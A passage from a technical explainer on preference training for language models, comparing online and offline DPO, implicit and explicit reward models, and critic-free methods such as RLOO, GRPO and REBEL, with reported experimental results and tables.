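The offline policy trained with DPO on the human comparisons. The online policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst, also with DPO. Because both used DPO, the choice of optimizer can't explain a difference in their results. They also had the same learning rate, batch size, β and number of updates. The online policy generated all its samples before training began, so this was a single round of iterative training, as described in the last section.

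GPT-4o judged the results on 600 test posts, and the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers reduced the number of human comparisons. A win rate measured on 600 posts has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance can't easily explain a gap this large.

Online training also improved a policy that had already completed offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the human comparisons did. Because GPT-4o's judgments might be biased toward the online policies, Swamy and colleagues also scored the policies on a training objective that combines fit to the human data with the KL penalty. A round of online training improved that score too.

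### Five explanations that fall short

Fresh samples may be valuable in themselves, as Tang and colleagues concluded after ruling out other explanations. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how the samples help, because the new labels come from a model trained on the old ones. In principle, one could compute the best policy directly from the reward model, without any samples. Swamy and colleagues also show that SPIN, which trains a model to prefer example answers to its own samples, has the same average update as ordinary fine-tuning when its loss is linear, because the terms from the model's own samples average to zero. Samples therefore add no information, but they may still help with computation, because an exact calculation over all possible summaries is impossible in practice.

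Another explanation is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference, as the coverage argument in the last section suggests. Swamy and colleagues reply that adding a KL penalty on fresh samples doesn't close the whole gap, that SimPO does well without a reference policy, and that their online and offline runs used the same regularizer. The last point is weaker than it looks, because DPO's loss constrains the policy only on the responses in its training data, and in the online runs the policy had just written those responses. The same regularizer may have kept the online policy closer to the reference than the offline one.

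The extra samples might also make optimization easier. A half-filled sudoku is easier to solve than one with the minimum number of clues, even though both determine the same solution. To test this, Swamy and colleagues had the online policy summarize additional posts and used the reward model to rank the summaries. This nearly tripled the training data but barely changed the win rate.

Reward models might also make better use of varied data than policies do, and the human comparisons covered summaries from many policies. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset in which the fine-tuned model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o picked the winner. Online training still improved the offline DPO policy, but when it started from the fine-tuned model, it only roughly matched offline DPO.

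Swamy and colleagues find that tie unsurprising because both methods trained on samples from the same model. But in their main comparison, which also started both methods from the fine-tuned model, online DPO led by 10 to 12 points. The lead disappeared once the offline data came from that model, so much of it may have been due to which model wrote the responses rather than to the reward model. This fits the last section's evidence that offline training works better on a model's own output.

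The last of the five explanations is that reward models generalize better than policies. The researchers compared three ways of scoring a summary: an ordinary reward model, the sum of a policy's log-probabilities over the tokens, and DPO's implicit reward, which also subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out human choices best, and the implicit reward did worst. They then used each score to pick the best of N new summaries. As N grew, the three scores ranked in the same order by the quality of the summaries they picked. So reward models did generalize better, but they were already better on the kind of data they had trained on, and that difference also needs an explanation.

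### A shortcut through the space of policies

Swamy and colleagues favor an explanation based on the generation–verification gap. It has two premises:

1. The reward function is simpler than the policy that is best for it.
2. A network needs fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one.

If both are true, a reward model fit to limited data is likely to be simple and close to the true reward. Online training then searches only the policies that are optimal for such rewards, while offline DPO has to search all the policies the network can represent.

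In a maze, for example, a model can learn the reward from comparisons showing that people prefer routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall. Learning the policy directly requires comparisons that show which way to turn in every cell. Reinforcement learning can use the learned reward to work out the turns by trial and error, so it uses computation in place of human data.

The second premise is needed because the reward model and the policy are nearly the same network. Older arguments for learning rewards depended on there being far fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies. Here the numbers are the same, so counting candidates favors neither method. Swamy and colleagues rely instead on research suggesting that large networks trained by gradient descent tend toward simple solutions. They cite several possible reasons for this tendency but don't test whether it holds for reward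 models.

They also prove that if the reward model comes from a restricted set of simple rewards and the policy optimizes it exactly, then of all the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, the result is the one that best explains the comparisons. An offline method that searched only these policies would find the same one, but there is no obvious way to restrict the search this way without first fitting a simple reward.

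A reward model can help without adding information because a learner may extract much less from the comparisons than the data processing inequality allows. A bias toward simple rewards can help the learner extract more if the true reward is simple.

*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a robotics paper, cites a theorem about imitation that supports the same idea. The theorem applies to learning from experts who solve the same task in different ways. With n demonstrations, the loss in reward from imitating the experts shrinks no faster than 1/√n, while the loss from learning a verifier and using it to choose actions shrinks like 1/n. A hundred times as much data cuts the verifier's loss by a factor of 100, but the imitator's by at most a factor of 10. Because the theorem concerns demonstrations rather than comparisons, it supports the general idea more than its application to DPO.

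### Why an implicit reward is harder to learn

Swamy and colleagues argue that DPO can't benefit from the same simplicity, even though it has an implicit reward, because its policy has to learn the token-by-token values that an earlier section called q\*. In reinforcement learning, such values form a Q-function.

Suppose a prompt asks for the two prime factors of 2,021, written as four digits with the smaller factor first. The reward is 10 for the correct answer, 4347, and 0 for anything else. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, but predicting the value of a first digit is harder. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, that value is, apart from a constant, the logarithm of the sum of e^reward over the 1,000 answers that begin with the digit. This is log(e¹⁰ + 999), or about 10.0, for a 4 and log 1,000, or about 6.9, for any other digit. A model has to know something about the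 factors to tell which first digit has the higher value before writing it.

A softmax turns Q-values into a policy, and a logarithm turns the policy back into Q-values, up to a constant at each step, so learning one is equivalent to learning the other. Going from a reward to its Q-values is hard because it requires solving the reinforcement learning problem. DPO is meant to learn that solution directly from the comparisons. The sparse-reward theorem of Shi and colleagues gives one formal case in which this takes more data than learning a reward model first.

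### Two tasks where the advantage should disappear

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when the policy is no more complicated than the reward. The researchers tried to create this situation in two ways.

One experiment simplified the policy by asking for two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. If a response were a single token, its Q-value would equal its reward, and there would be no gap between the two. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, chose the winners and judged the final summaries. A round of online DPO raised the offline policy's win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. The test used 6,000 posts, enough to detect a gain of a few points.

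In the other test, they complicated the reward by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. A verifier for this reward has to encode the reference summary for each post, and a model that encodes it can write it out. Online training gave no improvement over offline DPO. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't already reached the maximum.

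Both results agree with the prediction, but each has another plausible explanation. The 25 samples were only two words long and were drawn at a low temperature, which favors the most likely words, so many of them may have been identical. That would leave little difference between the best and the worst. In the ROUGE-L result, the reward model doesn't have access to the reference summary of a new post, so it may have ranked the samples poorly, and an inaccurate reward model would fail to help under almost any theory.

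The evidence for the first premise is also indirect. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries about as well as models of the same size, and that larger ones didn't help. This suggests that judging summaries doesn't require a large network. But the experiment measured network size rather than the complexity of the function the network learned, and it didn't show that writing a good summary requires more than judging one does.

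The constant gap across dataset sizes is also hard to interpret. With unlimited data, a simple reward should have no advantage, since the comparisons would fully determine the best policy. Swamy and colleagues say the available data are probably far from that point. This may be true, but a difference in who wrote the responses would also produce a gap that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

All of these experiments used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters on variants of one task, summarizing Reddit posts. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to be larger for agents and long conversations, which require more planning, but they didn't test this.

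### Judging without being able to generate

The Q-function argument is about learning the values of the best policy, but ranking two finished responses may require much less. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that an implicit reward can score every correct answer above every wrong one even if the policy almost never writes a correct answer.

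A policy's implicit reward can rank correct answers above incorrect ones even if the policy almost never writes a correct one. The implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, and a tiny probability can grow many times over and still be tiny. To score correct answers higher by a margin δ, the policy never needs to raise their total probability by more than a factor of e^(δ/β), which is about 20 when δ = 0.3 and β = 0.1. If the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a trillion tries, the trained policy can rank answers perfectly and still write a correct one only once in 50 billion tries.

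Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every large network. They trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on 1,000 networks, most often with ten points each. For each network, the preferred response was a valid route and the rejected one wasn't. On new networks, the policy didn't generate any valid routes, but its implicit reward ranked the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model.

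The experiment is stronger evidence than the theorem, because the main run used β = 0.01, where a margin of 0.3 lets the probability grow by a factor of 10 trillion. The result held for other values of β up to 0.1. However, this task may be unusually easy for an implicit reward. Each step of a route either follows a connection or doesn't, so a model can check the route token by token without planning ahead. The quality of a summary is harder to split into checks on individual tokens.

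Razin and colleagues say that a generation–verification gap may still explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, but that it doesn't explain why implicit rewards are worse at ranking responses. Swamy and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the worse ranking to the same gap.

### Sensitivity to wording

Razin and colleagues' own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact words of a response. Suppose the training data prefer "Yes" to "No", and training changes only the model's output layer. DPO raises the score for "Yes" and lowers the score for "No", but it doesn't change the weights for "Sure" and "Nope". Their relative probability stays the same, so the implicit reward can't distinguish between them. An ordinary reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole response, so if the representation of "Sure" resembles that of "Yes", its score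 rises too.

Razin and colleagues prove this for one-word responses when the internal representations are fixed. For longer responses the effect can be worse than a failure to generalize, because raising the probability of one wording lowers the probability of others that would fit in the same place. In an experiment with four small models, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of reward reached 100% accuracy on the original wording. On paraphrases, ordinary reward models still scored 100%, but implicit rewards scored about 2%, nearly always preferring the wrong answer.

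That test used only eight hand-written responses, which makes it easy for a model to learn the wording. The effect was smaller on real preference data. The table shows the average accuracy of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, all trained in full:

| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
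| Chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Similar math | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The result on math problems from another benchmark fits the explanation especially well, because the problems were of the same general kind but the solutions looked different. Razin and colleagues also tested two other possible causes by training ordinary reward models on the representations of every token instead of just the last, and implicit reward models without a reference policy. The difference in accuracy remained in both cases.

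But wording doesn't explain everything in the table. Models trained on chat judged math and code about 10 points better with the implicit reward, so an ordinary reward model isn't always better. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

Earlier results are also mixed. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward model with an ordinary reward model, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On data like the training data, the two were about equally accurate, with the ordinary reward model ahead in 52% of the comparisons. On other datasets it was ahead in more than 90%, though its accuracy was only 3 points higher on average and 7 points higher at most. Swamy and colleagues and Razin and colleagues both found a difference even on data like the training data, in summarization and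 chat. Lin and colleagues trained DPO for two passes over the data and the reward model for one, so training details may explain some of the disagreement.

### Separating the reward model from the fresh samples

Online training normally adds two things at once, a separate reward model and new responses. The helpfulness and harmlessness experiments of Zhang, Zhou and Cai included enough versions of DPO to estimate what each contributes. A larger reward model supplied both the original labels and the final judgments. For 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models, the table shows the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the preferred answers in the dataset:

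| | Without a separate reward model | With a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| New responses, over three rounds | 66.8% | 72.7% |

Training on new responses labeled with the policy's own implicit reward, without a separate reward model, gained 3.5 points over offline DPO. Training on the original responses with a reward model's probabilities as labels gained 4.7 points. Using both new responses and a reward model gained 9.4 points, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains. The new responses and the reward model each account for part of the advantage, and their contributions were similar in size.

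The comparison is imperfect because training on the original responses used probabilities, while training on the new ones used only winner and loser labels. When the new responses had probabilities too, the win rate rose to 74.3%. Against the starting model, the offline method with a reward model nearly matched iterative DPO, winning 82.7% of the time compared with 84.3%. It fell further behind against the preferred answers in the dataset, winning 53.2% compared with 61.1%.

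Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in chat with a 2-billion-parameter model. Offline DPO reached a win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. Two more rounds of training on new responses raised it to 11.1% when the training pairs were chosen using the implicit reward, and to 13.9% when they were chosen using an ordinary reward model. Here the reward model accounted for a larger share of the improvement.

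Zhang, Zhou and Cai offer another reason why ordinary reward models are more accurate. They assigned the winner of each training pair at random, then trained a DPO model and an ordinary reward model for three passes. DPO's loss fell almost to zero because it had memorized the labels. The ordinary reward model's loss stayed near 0.693, the loss from giving each response a 50% chance of winning. The researchers conclude that DPO can fit a larger set of preference functions, and that a more flexible model needs more data to reach the same accuracy.

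This result partly supports Swamy and colleagues' second premise, since the reward model had difficulty fitting a pattern with no simple rule behind it. It also suggests that the two model classes may not be equivalent in practice, even when both start from the same checkpoint. But each model was trained for three passes at one learning rate, and the reward model might have memorized the labels with longer training or a higher learning rate. In the main experiments of both papers, each method made only one pass through its data, which leaves little opportunity for memorization.

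How much a reward model helps also depends on the quality of the labels. Zhang, Zhou and Cai tested this by flipping a share of the training labels. With 30% flipped, iterative DPO still scored higher than offline DPO, 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO scored 11.3% and offline DPO 37.6%. The reward model was then so unreliable that training on its choices made the policy worse in each round, and the final policy lost to the starting one five times out of six.

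## Reinforcement learning without a critic

A developer who keeps the reward model and the fresh samples can still simplify the reinforcement learning. The critic is the obvious part to remove, since it takes up 45% of the memory when all four networks are the same size. Without the critic, the developer can also remove much of the rest of PPO.

### What the critic and clipping are for

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, is the simplest way to train on a reward. It samples a response, multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability by the reward, and moves the weights in that direction. The average update follows the gradient of expected reward, but single updates are very noisy.

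Suppose a policy with one parameter picks between two responses with equal probability, and their rewards are 11 and 10. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the other, so multiplying by the reward gives an update of either 5.5 or −5. The average update is 0.25, which correctly favors the better response, but averaging takes about 440 samples to bring the standard error down to 0.25.

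Subtracting a baseline from the reward fixes this. With a baseline of 10.5, the rewards become 0.5 and −0.5, and the update is 0.25 whichever response the policy picks. The baseline doesn't change the average update as long as it doesn't depend on the sampled response. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

PPO's critic provides a baseline for every token by predicting the reward still to come. Its predictions can also stand in for the outcome. If the critic predicts 0.4 before a token and 0.6 after it, and the finished response earns a reward of 1, the token's advantage could be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, based on the real outcome, or 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, based only on the critic. The second number is less noisy because it doesn't depend on how the rest of the response turned out, but it is wrong whenever the critic is wrong. PPO blends the two with a setting called λ, where 1 means using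 the outcome and 0 means relying on the critic.

PPO uses clipping because it makes several updates on each batch. PPO weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. This ratio starts at 1 but can become extreme as the policy changes, so clipping limits its effect on the update.

### Why a pretrained model may need neither

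*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that these safeguards suit networks that start from random weights. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates are less erratic. The reward model also scores only the finished response, so training can treat the whole response as a single action, without estimating the value of a partial response.

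"Back to Basics: Revisiting REINFORCE Style Optimization for Learning from Human Feedback in LLMs" tested PPO's critic and clipping by changing PPO's settings on Llama-7B, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The reward rose steadily as λ went from 0 to 1, which reduces PPO's reliance on the critic, so the critic's errors did more harm than the noise it removed would have. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and turning it off helped slightly if anything.

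A baseline is still useful, and there are cheap ones. REINFORCE can use the average of all past rewards, though this average is the same for easy and hard prompts. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples k responses to each prompt and compares each response with the others. GRPO also compares responses to the same prompt, but divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. The update in each case is the advantage A times the gradient of the response's log-probability, with

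$$A^{\text{REINFORCE}}=R-b,\qquad A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j,\qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

REINFORCE and RLOO subtract the KL penalty from the reward R. GRPO usually puts the penalty in the loss instead, and keeps PPO's clipping.

Suppose four samples have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. For a sample with reward 1, the other three average 1/3, so its RLOO advantage is 2/3. For a sample with reward 0, the others average 2/3, so its advantage is −2/3. GRPO subtracts the mean of all four rewards and divides by their standard deviation. Both are 0.5 here, so the advantages are 1 and −1. The table adds two other groups and a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

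| Rewards | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.67 and −0.67 | 0.50 and −0.50 | 1 and −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 and −0.33 | 0.75 and −0.25 | 1.73 and −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lambert shows that RLOO's advantages are k/(k − 1) times Dr. GRPO's, or 4/3 here, where k = 4, so the two differ only in scale. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that clipping also makes no difference if the developer makes one update per batch, because every ratio is then 1.

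### Results with learned reward models

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B to summarize Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on the helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH). GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries or with the preferred responses in the dataset. These were the win rates in 2024:

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
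|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| Critic kept, λ = 1, no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE, average past reward | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

RLOO far outperforms PPO, but little of the gap comes from dropping the critic. Setting λ to 1 and removing the clipping gained 3 to 20 points with the critic still in place. Replacing the critic with a simple average then gained at most 3 more, and the rest came from using several samples per prompt.

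The PPO runs may also have been poor. On HH with Llama, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 61 for RLOO with four samples, which suggests that something went wrong in training. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) cites a PPO run by Huang and colleagues that reached 77.6% on TL;DR at the same model size, practically the same as RLOO. It is safer to conclude that RLOO can match a well-tuned PPO while using one fewer network.

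Ahmadian and colleagues also tested RAFT, which fine-tunes only on the best of the k samples. With two samples, its average win rate was 56.1%, against 61.3% for RLOO. RAFT's performance also fell much more than RLOO's when the researchers added heavy noise to the rewards, presumably because RAFT depends entirely on identifying the best sample correctly.

REBEL goes further and replaces the policy gradient with regression. Gao and colleagues start from the same formula as DPO, but with the latest policy π_t as the reference and a reward model that supplies the scores. Taking the difference between two responses cancels Z(x), which leaves a target that the policy can fit directly:

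$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\right)^2$$

Here η sets the step size. With η = 1, a response that scores 0.5 higher than the other should become 1.65 times as likely relative to it, and one that scores 2 higher should become 7.4 times as likely. DPO would treat these two pairs alike, since it uses only which response won. IPO also uses a squared loss, but its target is the same for every pair.

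If the regression were perfect, each round of REBEL would give the best policy for that round's KL-penalized problem. For imperfect regression, Gao and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that, after T rounds, at least one of the policies falls short of any comparison policy's reward by at most on the order of √(1/T) + √(Cε), where ε is the regression error and C measures how well the samples cover the comparison policy.

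On TL;DR, with Pythia models of three sizes, they report these win rates:

| Method | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | 42.7% | 53.7% | 68.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% | – |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% (Huang and colleagues) |
| RLOO, 4 samples | – | – | 77.9% (Ahmadian and colleagues) |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% | 78.1% |

The most informative comparison is with iterative DPO, which was run using REBEL's code with the DPO loss swapped in. Using the size of the reward gap instead of a winner label added 7 to 8 points. REBEL beat PPO by about 3 points in the two smaller models, with a slightly higher KL divergence, and tied with it at 6.9B. REBEL took less time and memory than PPO or RLOO with four samples.

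In general chat, the advantage was smaller. When both methods started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and used the same pairs, one round of REBEL scored 48.3% on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and DPO scored 44.9%. On Arena-Hard, REBEL scored 34.5% and DPO 34.0%. Two more rounds of REBEL lowered its Arena-Hard score to 30.0%.

### GRPO and checkable answers

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 for a math model. It became widely used after the company released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, in January 2025. Most research on GRPO since then has used problems where a program checks the answer. The algorithm also works with a learned reward model, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents it, but not every finding from program-checked problems applies in that setting.

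Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) drop the KL penalty and the reference policy in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They reason that a rule-based checker, unlike a reward model, stays accurate however far training moves the policy. This argument doesn't apply to preference training, which still uses a reward model.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also found two biases in GRPO. One comes from averaging the loss over each response's tokens. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a push of −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less, and wrong answers tend to get longer. This may explain part of the growth in response length that people had attributed to better reasoning. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of the response's length, which stopped wrong answers from getting longer without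 hurting performance. The finding should also apply to preference training, because GRPO divides by length regardless of where the reward comes from. The researchers found the same division in popular open-source versions of PPO, some of which predate GRPO.

The other bias comes from the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the answers to a prompt are right or nearly all are wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the effect for large groups. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, Dr. GRPO maximizes the average of p, while GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p. The slope of that function is

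$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

which is 2 at p = 50%, 3.3 at 10% or 90%, and about 10 at 1% or 99%. An extra percentage point of success thus counts five times as much on a nearly hopeless or nearly solved prompt as on an even one. Lambert notes that this may be useful for hard prompts, where one correct answer among many failures can be the most valuable thing to learn from. It is harder to see the benefit for prompts that the policy already solves 99% of the time.

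GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify noise in reward-model scores, as ArenaRL's developers found. Scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 give the same advantages as scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The case for dropping the division therefore looks stronger with learned rewards than with checkable ones, though direct tests are scarce. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), dropping it raised scores by 0.06 on average when Llama 3.1 8B was trained to express its uncertainty. This result comes from outside math, but it doesn't test preference training.

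Clipping matters more in large reasoning runs than it did for Ahmadian and colleagues. Those runs often train on slightly outdated samples, and Lambert reports that the ratios for single tokens become unstable in large mixture-of-experts models. Clipping can then remove the gradient from rare tokens that begin an important step of reasoning. To address these problems, GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response, while CISPO caps the ratio but keeps the token's gradient.

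### Is GRPO a form of DPO?

When answers are simply right or wrong, GRPO's update has a revealing form. Suppose m of K samples are right and n are wrong, and let ḡ⁺ and ḡ⁻ be the average gradients of their log-probabilities. Ignoring clipping and length, the update is

$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar g^{+}-\bar g^{-}\big)$$

The factor is 0.5 for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. DPO's update for a preference pair is also a positive weight times the difference between two such gradients. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) uses this to prove that the two are equivalent "up to positive weighting", and *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO".

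*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) proves that GRPO and DPO are not equivalent, because GRPO's weight for a pair of answers depends on the rest of the group, which is not true of any DPO loss. In a group with one right and one wrong answer, the advantages differ by 2. Adding two more wrong answers raises the difference for the same pair to 2.31.

These proofs are compatible. Both methods use pairs of answers to make right answers more likely and wrong answers less likely, but they weight the pairs differently. In the three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues, changing only how often each comparison occurred changed which response DPO favored. DPO also gives a pair less weight as the implicit rewards of its two answers separate, while GRPO without a KL penalty keeps updating the model until every sample is right.

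The pairwise form also applies to reward-model scores, with each pair weighted by the difference between its two scores. GRPO with a learned reward therefore looks more like REBEL than DPO.

### Two samples instead of sixteen

If GRPO works by contrasting right and wrong answers, a group of two should be enough. Wu and colleagues tested this on math with Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Average accuracy across five benchmarks and five combinations of model and training data rose from 22.4% to 38.3% with two samples per prompt and to 39.4% with sixteen. Groups of two needed an eighth of the samples and about a fifth of the time. The two group sizes also performed similarly on geometry problems with images and on code.

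GRPO can estimate a baseline from groups of only two samples because the errors average out over many prompts, and a batch can hold eight times as many prompts with two samples each as with sixteen. If the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, a right answer is paired with a wrong one in 90% of groups, where its advantage is 1, and with another right one in the rest, where its advantage is 0. The average is 0.9, which is the right answer's true advantage over the policy's average. Two-sample GRPO therefore weights prompts as Dr. GRPO does.

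Two-sample training is weakest on hard problems. Wu and colleagues prove that eight groups of two samples are at least as likely to find a right answer as one group of sixteen, if the policy improves along the way. That proof doesn't cover their main experiment, where the two-sample runs used far fewer samples in total. The DeepSeek model solved 46.8% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 32 tries after two-sample training, and 56.4% after sixteen-sample training. The result was reversed for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one of its two training sets, so the gap may be partly noise.

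All of these rewards came from automatic checkers. With a reward model, two-sample GRPO would lose information, because dividing by the standard deviation turns any two different scores into advantages of 1 and −1, however small the gap. REBEL's lead over iterative DPO suggests that the size of the gap is worth keeping. RLOO keeps it, and in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments with reward models, its average win rate was nearly as high with two samples (61.3%) as with four (61.9%). Small groups therefore probably work for preference training too, if the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation.

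### When a critic may be worth its cost

All the critic-free methods above give every token in a response the same advantage. This matters little for a short summary, but if an agent takes fifteen good steps and then fails because of a mistake on the sixteenth, training discourages all sixteen. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues for critics on these grounds and attributes their poor record to weak value estimates, which it tries to improve with a generative critic.

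Critics are also hardest to train on long tasks. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a critic's estimates are badly biased when rewards are rare and come late. Work from the second half of 2026 tries to improve the estimates or reduce the compute they need. *Le Critique* (2026) reports better training on several reasoning tasks with a critic given extra information. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that a critic's values change mostly between an agent's turns and stay fairly stable within them. Its method sets an advantage for each turn, then adjusts it for individual tokens. With models of 4 and 30 billion parameters, it beat strong baselines on search, tool use and automation. *VETTA* (2026) also estimates values per turn and per token, using a critic with fewer layers than the policy.

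*One Act, Many Masks* (2026) describes GiGPO, which assigns credit to single steps without a critic. GiGPO finds situations that recur across an agent's attempts and compares what the agent did next each time.

Ahmadian and colleagues' argument assumes that the only real reward comes at the end, so it is weaker when intermediate steps are also rewarded, which they didn't test. Suppose an agent passes an early check, fails a later one, and ends up with exactly the average total reward for its group. If training treats the whole attempt as one action, the attempt's advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing from either check. A version of GRPO for step rewards credits each step with the normalized rewards that follow it, so a critic is optional in this case too.

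The remaining argument for a critic is that it can supply a baseline for a single attempt, while RLOO and GRPO need at least two and learn nothing when all the attempts get the same reward. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts will all fail in 66% of cases. A critic would assign those eight failures a small negative advantage, but it couldn't supply a correct answer. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) addresses these uniform failures by giving harder questions a larger share of the attempts.

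Small groups also make success look more common than it is. If one of four samples for a problem is right, the estimated success rate is 25%, even if the true rate is 10%. In a very large group, GRPO would give a right answer to that problem an advantage of 3. In groups of four with both right and wrong answers, the average advantage for a right answer is about 1.5. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias. An accurate critic would remove it, because it can learn the success rate from similar problems.

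## How much each component matters in controlled comparisons

Ahmadian and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both ran PPO on Reddit summaries with models of the same size, but their results differed by ten points. Many papers report differences no larger than that between different algorithms. To measure what a component contributes, researchers have to change only that component.

### What has to stay the same

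Besides the method, a score depends on the starting model, the data, the effort spent on tuning, the amount of computation and the judge. Researchers can rarely equalize all of these. PPO and DPO can learn from the same labels, but PPO also generates and scores new responses, so it needs more computation. Giving both methods the same number of trial runs doesn't quite equalize tuning effort either, because PPO has more settings to get right.

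Researchers usually compromise on tuning. Some search for good settings for every method and compare the best runs, which takes a lot of compute and can favor a method that had a lucky run. Others use default settings throughout, which is closer to what most developers do but puts any method whose defaults don't suit the model at a disadvantage. The choice of judge matters too, because a judge that also supplied the rewards may favor policies that have learned its quirks.

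### Tuning can reverse the verdict

In early 2024, ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO, while DPO models led many academic benchmarks. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether DPO was better or whether academics had tuned PPO badly. They trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on programming problems. For PPO, the reward was 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. Iterative DPO used pairs of correct and incorrect programs. The table shows the share of problems each model solved within five tries, at three levels of difficulty.

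| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + normalized advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference policy | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Normalizing puts the advantages in each batch on a common scale. A moving reference policy slowly follows the policy being trained instead of staying frozen. These changes reversed the ranking of PPO and DPO on introductory problems. Basic PPO made the model much worse and scored 16 points below DPO, but PPO with the changes scored 10 points above it.

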